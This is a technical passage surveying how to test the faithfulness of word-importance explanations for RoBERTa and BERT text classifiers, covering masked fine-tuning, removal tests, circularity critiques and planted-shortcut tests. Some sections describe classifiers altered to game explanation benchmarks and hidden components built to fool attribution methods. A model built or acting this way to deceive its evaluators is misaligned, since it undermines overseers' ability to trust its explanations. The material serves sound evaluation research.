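Ordinary fine-tuning shows a classifier only complete texts. Masked fine-tuning changes the batches, the small groups of texts that the model learns from at each training step:

1. Draw a batch of labelled texts at random.
2. Leave every second text complete.
3. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100%, with every rate equally likely.
4. Replace each token of that text with [MASK] with a probability equal to the rate.
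5. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.

With a masking rate of 40%, a 20-token review loses about eight tokens. Its label stays the same, so the model has to predict that label from the other twelve.

The masking rate varies because a removal test masks anything from none of a text to all of it, whereas pretraining hides only about 12% to 15% of the tokens. Training also includes complete texts to preserve ordinary accuracy. When Madsen and colleagues masked every training text, the classifiers did worse on complete texts and training was often unstable. They put masked and complete texts together in every batch because switching between batches of each kind can make training oscillate.

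Training makes several passes over the data, called epochs, and the program keeps the version of the model that does best on a separate validation set. Masked fine-tuning uses two copies of this set, one complete and one randomly masked. When half of the training texts contained masks, the choice of validation texts hardly mattered. Even when none of them did, the version that did best on masked validation texts could often handle masks. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always destroy a model's ability to handle masks straight away.

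Hase and colleagues had used a similar method in 2021. They added a second copy of each training text that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets.

Madsen and colleagues found no average loss in performance over their 16 data sets, and performance on some tasks improved slightly. The smaller RoBERTa reached 94% accuracy on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and 87% on MNLI (sentence pairs with the same task as e-SNLI). Training needed more epochs, up to about twice as many.

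Two cases were less stable. CB, another set of sentence pairs, has only 200 training examples, and the smaller model's F1 score on it averaged 65%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 83%. The larger model sometimes failed to learn the two harder reasoning tasks, in as many as three of five runs. Madsen and colleagues used RoBERTa's default training settings throughout and think better settings would probably prevent the larger model's failures.

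### Checking that masked texts are familiar to the model

For most masked texts, nobody knows how accurate a sensible classifier should be. But when every word is masked, it should be at least as accurate as always giving the most common answer. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached that accuracy, while ordinarily fine-tuned ones did not.

The check is weaker for tasks with two texts, because the study masks and scores only the first text, such as the first sentence of an MNLI pair, and treats the second as additional input. If the second sentence stays visible, it may contain clues to the answer, which would make always giving the most common answer an easy baseline to match.

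For everything between 0% and 100%, Madsen and colleagues used MaSF, a statistical test that other researchers had developed for images. It checks whether the numbers inside the model look the way they do for familiar inputs:

1. Run the validation texts through the classifier, masked at random as in training, and record the numbers that each layer produces. These recordings define what is normal.
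2. Run a test text through the classifier. For each of the numbers that a layer holds per token, keep the largest value across all tokens.
3. Compare each of these values with the recordings. Its p-value is the share of validation texts with a higher value or the share with a lower one, whichever is smaller.
4. Merge the p-values within each layer, then merge the layers, to get one p-value for the text.
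5. Merge the p-values of all test texts into one for the data set. A result below 0.05 means that some of the texts are out-of-distribution.

MaSF has to merge its p-values because the test makes thousands of comparisons, and about one in twenty would fall below 0.05 by chance. Within layers and across texts, it uses Simes's method, which sorts the p-values, multiplies each by the number of p-values, divides it by its rank, and takes the smallest result. For p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, this gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.30, so the merged value is 0.03. Across layers, it uses Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values.

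Madsen and colleagues applied the test to texts masked in the order that each importance method chose, since these texts might still be unfamiliar to a classifier that copes with random masking. The masked texts passed in almost all cases with masked fine-tuning, while most data sets failed at some masking levels with ordinary fine-tuning. *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?*, Madsen's plain-language account of the study, gives the example of MRPC, a data set of sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing.

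BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, passed even with ordinary fine-tuning. Its small training set can't fully explain this, because MRPC's is even smaller (2,934 examples) and MRPC failed.

A few data sets, such as the two-sentence reasoning task, failed MaSF at 100% masking despite masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the test, because masking rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and so very few validation texts are fully masked. Accuracy at that level was as good as expected, which supports their explanation. More generally, MaSF can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar, and it doesn't measure how good the model's answers are.

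### Turning the test into a score

The removal test follows Recursive ROAR, but without the retraining. It masks the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores, recalculates the scores on the partly masked text, and continues in steps of 10% until every token is masked. Madsen and colleagues measured performance on the test set at each step, and repeated the test with tokens masked in random order. Recalculating the scores particularly helps leave-one-out, which can detect a repeated clue once the other copy is masked. The results therefore apply to leave-one-out with repeated scoring, and a single set of scores could do worse on repetitive texts.

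The area between the curves (ACU) is the average gap between performance with random masking and with the method's masking. The relative version (RACU), the faithfulness score from the Recursive ROAR study, divides the ACU by the average height of the random curve above its end point. The table shows an invented example with three measurements.

| Share masked | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, method | Gap | Random curve above its end point |
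|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 70 | 55 | 15 | 20 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The gap averages 7.5 points in each half, so ACU is 7.5 points. The random curve's height averages 30 points in the first half and 10 in the second, or 20 overall. RACU is therefore 7.5/20 = 37.5%.

A ranking that removed all the useful information immediately would score 100%. Rankings by signed scores can exceed 100% because they first mask the words that support the correct label, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. If accuracy in the example fell to 20% at the halfway point, the gap there would be 50 points, ACU would be 25 points and RACU would be 125%.

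Results above 100% also occur with absolute scores, but less often. On the three-sentence reasoning task, integrated gradients reached 100.9% with absolute scores, so performance must have dropped below its fully masked level at some point. This probably happened because the stories still contained wrong answers after the right one was masked.

RACU can also be high because random masking does little harm. On BoolQ, the random curve was only about 8 points above its end point on average, so a gap of that size counts as 100%. RACU is therefore useful for comparing methods on one data set, but a higher figure on BoolQ than on SST-2 doesn't mean a method is more faithful on BoolQ.

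### Results for the smaller model

Madsen and colleagues replaced words with [MASK] for leave-one-out. For integrated gradients, they used 20 steps and a baseline of zero embeddings. As the published algorithm is written, both methods explain the correct label rather than the predicted one, so a signed ranking starts with the words that most support the correct label.

The table shows Madsen and colleagues' RACU scores, in percent, for the smaller RoBERTa, averaged over five training runs. An asterisk marks pairs of leave-one-out and integrated gradients scores whose 95% intervals overlap. The simple gradient uses the L2 norm, so its scores are always absolute.

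| Data set | Leave-one-out, signed | Integrated gradients, signed | Leave-one-out, absolute | Integrated gradients, absolute | Simple gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, short review sentences | 171.3 | 105.6 | 54.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 130.7 | 77.3 | 39.8* | 35.4* | 47.8 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 186.6 | 113.5 | 73.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 195.7 | 104.3 | 66.7 | 51.3 | 49.6 |
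| RTE, sentence pairs | 344.8 | 156.6 | 73.2* | 55.9* | 73.9 |
| CB, sentence pairs | 131.4* | 97.6* | 67.4* | 67.5* | 64.7 |
| QNLI, questions and possible answers | 147.7 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 174.4 | 59.9 | 47.0 | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 195.4 | 81.3 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 40.0 |
| CoLA, grammatical or not | 177.2 | 27.5 | 57.9 | 29.8 | 43.4 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 323.1 | 118.3 | 65.2 | 37.8 | 50.1 |
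| Hospital records, anaemia | 165.2* | 161.8* | 49.2* | 52.1* | 62.1 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 193.4 | 115.8 | 89.0* | 90.5* | 91.8 |
| bAbI-1, reasoning from one sentence | 129.9* | 124.2* | 91.2* | 93.7* | 91.9 |
| bAbI-2, reasoning from two sentences | 136.0* | 136.3* | 96.3* | 98.3* | 96.3 |
| bAbI-3, reasoning from three sentences | 160.5* | 152.5* | 97.0* | 100.9* | 97.3 |

With signed scores, leave-one-out was ahead on 15 of the 16 data sets, and the intervals did not overlap on 11 of them. Integrated gradients led only on bAbI-2, by 0.3 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

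On SST-2, the classifier's accuracy is about 51% when texts are fully masked. From the reported areas, accuracy averaged roughly 81% over the whole test with random masking, 49% with signed integrated gradients and 30% with signed leave-one-out. Both methods found words that the model used, but leave-one-out was much better at reversing the model's answers.

With absolute scores, the two methods were closer. Leave-one-out was ahead on ten data sets, and on eight of those the intervals did not overlap. Integrated gradients was level or slightly ahead on the other six, always with overlapping intervals. On four of these six (diabetes and the three reasoning tasks), every figure in the last three columns is about 89% or higher. Madsen and colleagues infer that only a few words in such texts are critical. If so, any reasonable method will find them, and the close results are weak evidence about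 which method is better.

The intervals describe variation between training runs. Two methods that explain the same five classifiers can differ consistently even if their intervals overlap, so a run-by-run comparison, which the paper doesn't provide, might have settled some of the close cases.

ACU gives a rough overall summary, although it mixes accuracy with other performance measures. Averaged over the 16 data sets, it is 42.5 points for signed leave-one-out and 26.8 for signed integrated gradients. For absolute scores, the averages are 16.5 and 14.8. The advantage of leave-one-out therefore seems to come largely from distinguishing words that support an answer from words that oppose it. The gap may also be smaller for absolute scores because the effects of supporting and opposing words partly cancel, which leaves less room for any method to stand out.

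### The simple gradient and input-times-gradient

The simple gradient did better than absolute integrated gradients on nine of the 16 data sets, and its average ACU was also higher, at 15.9 points. It beat both integrated gradients and absolute leave-one-out on the two sets of hospital records, on IMDB and, by less than a point, on RTE. Only its lead on the anaemia records fell outside both intervals. For someone who needs only absolute scores, these results give little reason to run the extra steps of integrated gradients.

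For signed scores, the steps in integrated gradients make a large difference. Input-times-gradient, which omits them, was the worst method in the study. Its signed version did worse than a random ranking on seven data sets, with intervals entirely below zero, and scored −12.2% on SST-2. Integrated gradients beat the random ranking on all 16 data sets. Madsen and colleagues call input-times-gradient's poor result surprising and wonder whether integrated gradients would improve without the multiplication by the input.

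Hase and colleagues also tested integrated gradients on classifiers whose training included texts with missing words. They compared it with LIME, several search methods and random search, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best, giving every method the same amount of compute. Only their own local search method consistently beat random search. Random search is a much stronger baseline than a random ranking because it tests candidate sets on the model, so this result is compatible with the success of integrated gradients in the later study. It does suggest that when there is enough compute to run the model many times, using those runs to test removals works better than using them to compute gradients.

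### What changed compared with retraining

Eight of the data sets also appeared in the Recursive ROAR study, where integrated gradients had mixed results. The table compares the method's absolute RACU scores under the two procedures.

| Data set | Recursive ROAR | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32.9 | 45.3 |
| IMDB | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| SNLI | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 12.5 | 52.1 |
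| Hospital records, diabetes | 26.1 | 90.5 |
| bAbI-1 | 48.2 | 93.7 |
| bAbI-2 | 42.0 | 98.3 |
| bAbI-3 | −27.9 | 100.9 |

Madsen says the improvement is often twofold to fivefold. That fits the results on the hospital records and the first two reasoning tasks, but there was little or no gain on the film reviews and SNLI. The largest change was on bAbI-3, where integrated gradients went from worse than random to about the maximum.

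Madsen and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that masked fine-tuning avoids the label leak that can make methods look less faithful under retraining. The other is that gradient-based methods behave better on robust models, as earlier work on images found, and a classifier that tolerates missing words is robust in one sense. The first would mean that integrated gradients was always better than its Recursive ROAR scores indicated, and the second that the new classifiers are easier to explain. The experiment can't separate the two because it changed the classifiers and the test at the same time. Either way, the poor scores for integrated gradients on the reasoning tasks do not carry over to classifiers of this kind.

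### The larger model and beam search

Results were similar for the larger RoBERTa. With signed scores, leave-one-out scored higher than integrated gradients on all 16 data sets, and the intervals didn't overlap on 11 of them. Leave-one-out scored 164.0% on SST-2 and 161.9% on MNLI, while integrated gradients scored 133.1% and 91.1%. On IMDB the gap was 16 points, down from 53 with the smaller model, and the intervals overlapped.

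With absolute scores, leave-one-out was ahead on 12 data sets, but clearly so on only six. Integrated gradients was clearly ahead on two, with 103.2% against 98.7% on bAbI-3 and 88.7% against 86.6% on the diabetes records. Both leads were small, and training on bAbI-3 was sometimes unstable.

The study also ran beam search, which looks for the order of masking that lowers the output fastest. Four data sets had texts too long for it. On each of the other 12, it beat signed integrated gradients with both models. It beat signed leave-one-out on nine of the 12 with the smaller model and ten with the larger one. On SST-2 with the smaller model, it scored 187.3%, compared with 171.3% for leave-one-out.

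Leave-one-out did clearly better on BoolQ, with 323.1% against 261.4%. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can happen because the search may discard the best order early. Another reason may be that the search looks for the largest fall in the model's probability, while the test counts correct answers, and the two do not always change together.

### Running times

The times below are for the smaller model on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. They cover a whole test set, including the repeated scoring as more of each text is removed.

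| Data set | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | about 25 hours | about 7 hours | not feasible |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 32 minutes | not feasible |
| bAbI-2 | 39 minutes | 10 minutes | 21 hours |
| SST-2 | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |
| MNLI | 19 minutes | 35 minutes | 5 hours 44 minutes |

IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so leave-one-out took about 3.6 seconds per review and integrated gradients about one second. With the larger model, the totals rose to about 73 hours for leave-one-out and 20 hours for integrated gradients.

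Leave-one-out was slower than integrated gradients on 11 data sets and faster on five. All five have two texts per example, and leave-one-out needs one run for each token only in the text it scores. Integrated gradients needs 20 steps regardless of the number of tokens, and each step processes both texts.

Once the scores had been calculated, measuring their faithfulness took only 38 minutes for all 16 data sets and all methods, with one training run of the smaller model. Calculating the scores took 145 hours, much of it for IMDB and for beam search. Masked fine-tuning did not lengthen training in this study, because the number of epochs was the same with and without it.

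### Limits of the study

Madsen and colleagues did not run the same comparison on ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers. They argue that the result would be meaningless because masked texts are out-of-distribution for those models. They therefore did not directly test their claim that masked fine-tuning makes importance scores more faithful. BoolQ might have allowed a partial test, because ordinary classifiers passed MaSF there. The results show how the methods compare on classifiers with masked fine-tuning, but not that the order would be different without it.

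Leave-one-out also uses the same mask token as the removal test. Madsen and colleagues expected occlusion methods to do well for that reason, and regard this as a benefit of their classifiers. It could equally mean that the test favors leave-one-out.

The approach has to be planned before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning a finished classifier again produces a different model to explain. It also depends on pretraining with masks, so it does not transfer directly to decoder-only models, although the paper suggests ways to teach them a mask token. All the results come from one family of models. The test measures only faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether people would find the scores useful.

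As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest later work, by Zheng and colleagues, supports the case for training on masks. They found that an ordinary removal test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. But their method fine-tunes a stand-in model, and they did not repeat the comparison between leave-one-out and integrated gradients.

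## Whether masking tests favour leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores words by masking them, and the test it won on mask-trained classifiers also masks words. If that test masked only one word per text, leave-one-out would win by definition. It masks many, so leave-one-out was not guaranteed to win, but the test may still favour it.

### The charge of circularity

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to removal tests in general. A removal test measures how much a set of tokens matters by removing it, so the test is itself a method of scoring importance. When the set contains one token, that method is leave-one-out. They argue that a removal test measures how similar the method being tested is to the test's own method, which nobody has shown to be faithful.

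If they are right, a method will do better the more closely the test resembles it. They checked this on a BERT classifier of review sentences, using three methods: leave-one-out with deletion, input marginalization, and HEDGE. HEDGE divides a text into smaller and smaller spans and scores each span by replacing everything else with padding tokens. The tests changed 20% of the words. Higher values are better in every column.

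| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test pads lowest-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method beat the others on the test most like it, and a second way of summarising the results gave the same winners. Pham and colleagues had found the same pattern for deletion and replacement. The padding column is harder to interpret, because that test changes both which words it replaces and what it replaces them with. Ju and colleagues did not include integrated gradients, which removes no words and so has no closely matching removal test.

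The paper describes two other traps, which don't affect the masking comparison. One is to treat human explanations as the truth. Ju and colleagues deleted the questions from a reading-comprehension test, and their model still gave its original answer 64% of the time, so a faithful explanation of that model could look absurd to people. The other is to assume that similar texts should get similar scores. They built a classifier that first selects 20% of a text's words and then predicts from those alone. When they made small wording changes that didn't alter the prediction, the classifier often selected none of the same words. This is a problem for the check that compares scores across translations, but not for a test that masks words in a single text.

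### The size of the head start

Zhou and Shah compared leave-one-out and integrated gradients on an ordinary RoBERTa classifier of review sentences. Leave-one-out and the tests both deleted words, and each method scored the complete text only once. Integrated gradients used a baseline of zero embeddings.

| Ranking | Label changes when the top token goes | Share of tokens removed before the label changes | Comprehensiveness |
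|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% | 0.509 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.525 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.682 |
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.740 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.218 |

Leave-one-out was bound to win the first column. In the other two, where the tests remove more words, integrated gradients matched or slightly beat it, and LIME beat both. Using the same kind of removal as the test was therefore not enough for leave-one-out to win. This evidence comes from one classifier that never learned to handle deleted words, so it doesn't show what would happen with a mask-trained one. It does suggest looking for other reasons why leave-one-out did so well with mask training.

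### A zero baseline and 20 steps

One possible reason is that Madsen and colleagues used zero embeddings as the baseline for integrated gradients, while the test replaces words with [MASK]. Masked fine-tuning trains a classifier to handle [MASK] but not zero embeddings. Leave-one-out therefore always uses a familiar kind of input, while integrated gradients collects its gradients at unfamiliar points.

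This probably puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, though by how much is unknown. On ordinary classifiers, Enguehard found that a [MASK] baseline helped, but Aghababaei and colleagues found that it hurt. Using only 20 steps may also add some error, since the studies that found stable rankings used 50 or more.

Rerunning integrated gradients on the same classifiers with a [MASK] baseline and 20, 50 and 300 steps could settle this. At the speed of the original experiment, 300 steps would take about an hour on SST-2. A second experiment could train classifiers to accept zero embeddings as well as [MASK], then run both methods and the test with each. If leave-one-out with [MASK] still did better when the test used zero embeddings, a shared mask token could not explain its lead.

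### Pushing the classifier to the opposite label

Signed rankings mask the supporting words first, so they can push accuracy below its level on fully masked text. Madsen and colleagues say this may make it unfair to compare signed with absolute scores, and leave the judgement to the reader.

The effect also matters when both methods use signed scores. On SST-2 with the smaller model, the area between the curves was 51.6 points for signed leave-one-out and 31.8 for signed integrated gradients. A ranking that brought accuracy down to the fully masked level immediately and kept it there would score about 30. At least 21 of leave-one-out's points must therefore come from pushing accuracy below that level. With absolute scores, leave-one-out led integrated gradients by only 2.9 points.

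This favours leave-one-out in the signed comparison, because its sign shows directly whether masking the next word would help or hurt the label, while integrated gradients takes its sign from an average over the whole path. Whether this is unfair depends on what the scores are for. Finding which words support a prediction requires correct signs, so leave-one-out deserves credit for them. If the only goal is to find which words the model used, the absolute results should get more weight.

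Two changes to the test would help separate these abilities. One is to give no credit for accuracy below the fully masked level. The other is to add a reverse run that masks the opposing words first, which should raise the probability of the label. A method with correct signs should do well in both runs.

### Scoring again after every 10%

The test recalculates both methods' scores after masking each additional 10% of the tokens. This matters more for leave-one-out, which can miss repeated clues that integrated gradients scores as important from the start.

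Recalculation also makes leave-one-out more like a search for the best possible test result. The test masks a 20-token sentence two tokens at a time, so the procedure is close to choosing the word whose masking does the most damage at every step. Madsen and colleagues describe beam search as a recursive version of leave-one-out.

Zhou and Shah's figures suggest how much this could matter. Leave-one-out with a single set of scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.509, while beam search with a beam of one, which rescores the remaining words after each choice, reached 0.717. The comparison isn't exact, because their search was also designed to keep the output high when only the top words were left. They also didn't measure how much integrated gradients would gain from rescoring.

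To find out, researchers could score each complete text once and mask its tokens in the fixed order set by those scores. This would take less computation than the original experiment and be closer to ordinary use, since a person reading an explanation normally sees one set of scores. Leave-one-out's lead would probably shrink, especially on texts that repeat their clues.

### Searching for the best test result

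Beam search resembles the test most closely, because it looks for the ranking that scores best on it. Zhou and Shah consider this a merit. They ask why, if a high comprehensiveness score makes an explanation good, anyone should use a method that doesn't aim for one.

The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. To check for this, Zhou and Shah tried beam search on four tests it had not optimised for, including the two in the first columns of the table above. It did well on three. On the fourth, a random ranking came first, which they attribute to a flaw in that test. They also added random noise to the rankings, in case the search had found fragile orders that worked only by accident. Beam search's results worsened slightly faster than those of other methods, but it stayed ahead on comprehensiveness even with a lot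 of noise.

These checks suggest that beam search does more than exploit one formula. They don't resolve Ju and colleagues' objection, because all four of the other tests also remove words. Zhou and Shah accept the more general problem that someone can design a test to favour any method, for example by measuring how close other methods' scores are to its own. They would rather judge explanations by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding a false clue that a model relies on.

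### Higher scores for the same explanations

Beam search changes the explanation and leaves the model alone. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did the reverse. They changed how a classifier responds to incomplete texts but kept its predictions and explanations for complete texts:

1. Take an ordinary BERT classifier and an explanation method, and treat the top 10% of tokens in each text as the explanation.
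2. Train a second BERT model to tell apart complete texts, explanations alone, and texts without their explanation. For incomplete texts, it also learns which class the explanation was for.
3. Pass complete texts to the original classifier as usual.
4. If the input is an explanation alone, return a probability of 1 for its class. If the explanation is missing, return 0 for that class.

On long film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.26 to 0.83. It raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, far higher than integrated gradients scored without it. F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4%.

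The trick can't explain why leave-one-out beat integrated gradients, since Madsen and colleagues tested both on the same classifiers. It is more of a problem for comparisons between classifiers. Like the trick, masked fine-tuning changes how a model responds to incomplete texts while leaving its accuracy on complete ones about the same. It isn't meant to deceive, but integrated gradients' higher scores on mask-trained classifiers don't prove that the explanations became more faithful.

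Similar tricks can make the methods' results misleading. Ju and colleagues describe a hidden detector that could recognise the inputs leave-one-out creates and send them to an unrelated model. Another attack adds a component that leaves predictions unchanged but produces large gradients for chosen tokens. Ju and colleagues reply that people who can inspect the model would notice such additions. A developer checking their own classifier can do that, but an outsider who sees only its outputs cannot.

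Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, an evaluation method meant to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. It uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the correct label from only the words in an explanation. To evade detection, they picked the words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the class the classifier had predicted. They used no other information about the classifier. The EVAL-X model was right 83.7% of the time with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100 words, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5% on complete reviews.

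Training on masks did not prevent this, because typical words do predict the label. The test used by Madsen and colleagues is less prone to this problem. It masks words in the input of the classifier under study, so typical words would score well only if that classifier responded to them. Even so, a ranking based on word counts and the correct label would be a useful addition to the random ranking. If it scored nearly as well as leave-one-out, a high score would be weak evidence that a method had revealed anything about a particular model.

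### Leave-one-out as a yardstick

Some studies skip the removal test and treat leave-one-out as the standard for judging other methods. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. According to *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), attention correlated only weakly with the other two, which correlated well with each other. Jain and Wallace kept the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the gradients miss any effect a word has by changing those weights.

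*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) studied models that attend to fewer tokens. This sparse attention agreed even less with other importance scores than ordinary attention did, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

Madsen and colleagues object that a weak correlation doesn't show that attention is unfaithful unless the scores it is compared with are faithful. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this limitation and say that gradients and leave-one-out are not enough on their own to interpret a model.

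You et al. rely on leave-one-out more heavily, calling it the "ground truth" for testing layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is a family of methods that pass the output back through the network and divide it among the inputs at each layer. One version, AttnLRP, also passes credit through the attention weights, while another, CP-LRP, treats those weights as fixed.

The table shows their results for BERT on short review sentences (SST) and long film reviews (IMDB). The removal gap is the model's output when the least important tokens are removed first minus its output when the most important are removed first, so a larger gap is better.

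| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Integrated gradients had almost no correlation with leave-one-out and did much worse on the removal test. The paper gives the general formula for integrated gradients but doesn't say which baseline it used or how it combined each token's numbers, and either choice could have affected the result.

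Both versions of LRP had larger removal gaps than leave-one-out, about twice as large on the long IMDB reviews. The study removed tokens from those reviews in blocks of 16, which may have put leave-one-out at a disadvantage because it scores tokens one at a time. But if leave-one-out correctly showed which words matter, CP-LRP should not have done so much better on IMDB, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with leave-one-out's. Leave-one-out therefore isn't a reliable standard for ranking words that a test will remove together.

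The choice of measure also affects the paper's main conclusion. You et al. say that passing credit through the softmax step in attention is a major source of error, because CP-LRP skips that step and agrees better with leave-one-out. Yet on SST, AttnLRP had a slightly larger removal gap than CP-LRP, so by that measure the supposed error did no harm.

### What training on masks can answer

The simplest reply to the charge of circularity is that masking is the right test for someone who wants to know what the model would do without a word. Leave-one-out measures this directly, so its success doesn't mean the test is biased. On this view, a poor result for integrated gradients shows only that the method predicts the effects of masking poorly, and it may still describe something else about the model correctly.

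Ju and colleagues would answer that no kind of removal is known to be the faithful one, so researchers can choose whichever suits their favourite method. Masked fine-tuning weakens this objection. A classifier trained on masked texts has learned that [MASK] stands for a missing word, which is a reason to prefer it to deletion or padding. This training also largely removes the worry that the output reflects how unusual the input is.

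Training the model on masked text doesn't remove the circularity. Hsia and colleagues similarly argue that making altered texts familiar to the model does not by itself make a removal test good. Such training may even increase leave-one-out's advantage, because it makes both the method and the test more reliable without making the path of integrated gradients any more familiar to the model.

Leave-one-out and a masking test can also miss the same word. A mask-trained classifier learns to predict the label from the words that remain, and it may partly infer a hidden word from its context. A predictable word, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", could then score near zero with leave-one-out, as it did with input marginalization, even if the classifier uses the word when it is present. Masking only that word in a test would give the same result. No test that only masks words can detect this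 mistake, so checking for it requires a case where researchers already know which words the model uses.

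## Tests with planted clues and known answers

Several research groups have built test cases in which they know the decisive words in advance, then checked whether a method ranks those words first. These tests don't involve removing any words from the text. Sarpong and Commey consider them especially useful for language because many of the false clues that models pick up are single words or fixed phrases, which researchers can insert and verify.

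### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts, simple clues that give away the label, in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not:

1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and let the tokens decide the label, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the data set 20% larger.
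3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens of these texts with each method and see whether the planted ones come out on top.

The fourth step checks that the model relies on the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the enlarged data were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for those trained on the original data. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

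Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token gives the label. In the second, a token gives the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first gives the label. The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little. They also inserted single tokens from these rules into some ordinary texts without changing the label, to make the model less likely to treat the altered texts as a special case.

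### Which methods found the planted tokens

Precision is the share of the top-ranked one or two tokens that were planted, with the number depending on the size of the shortcut. The table shows the results for BERT. Integrated gradients is computed on the logit here, and "simple gradient" uses the L2 norm.

| Texts and shortcut | Simple gradient | LIME | IG, [MASK] baseline | IG, padding baseline | IG, zero baseline |
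|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, one token | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Short reviews, token in context | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Short reviews, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Long reviews, one token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Long reviews, token in context | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Long reviews, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
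| Comments, one token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The simple gradient found nearly every planted token. Integrated gradients did best with [MASK] as its baseline in most cases, but it still missed many tokens. On long reviews with the token-in-context rule, a reader would have to go through an average of about 110 words of its ranking to find both planted tokens, compared with two for the simple gradient. Explaining the probability instead of the logit made the [MASK] version worse, and its precision on the single-token comments fell from 0.69 to 0.27. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little.

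With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as input-times-gradient in all nine cases. This may be because BERT rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread just after the embedding step. If the path shrinks the numbers before the rescaling, the rescaling undoes the shrinking, so the later layers receive the same input at almost every point on the path and the extra points add nothing. This explanation can't hold for every implementation, because integrated gradients with a zero baseline did far better than input-times-gradient on the mask-trained classifiers.

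The ranking of the methods changed with both the model and the shortcut. On an LSTM, the simple gradient's precision for single-token shortcuts in comments was only 0.37, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored 1.00. Input-times-gradient found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM, but its precision was 0.35 for the token-in-context rule on long reviews. The way each token's values were merged into one score mattered as much as in other tests. Using the mean instead of the L2 norm lowered the simple gradient's precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. All these figures come from one training run per model.

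Bastings and colleagues did not test leave-one-out. The closest method they tested was LIME, which removes many tokens at once. LIME often did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with [MASK] (0.88 against 0.62 for the token-in-context rule on short reviews). They suspect this is because fine-tuning used the unknown-word token but never [MASK]. Masked fine-tuning addresses this problem.

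Leave-one-out might have done poorly in the main version of this test. In about half of the altered reviews, the planted token points to the label that the review already had, so removing it may leave the model just as confident. The study also used texts in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label. Those texts would test leave-one-out more fairly, and they gave very similar results for the methods the study included.

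### Texts joined from several sources

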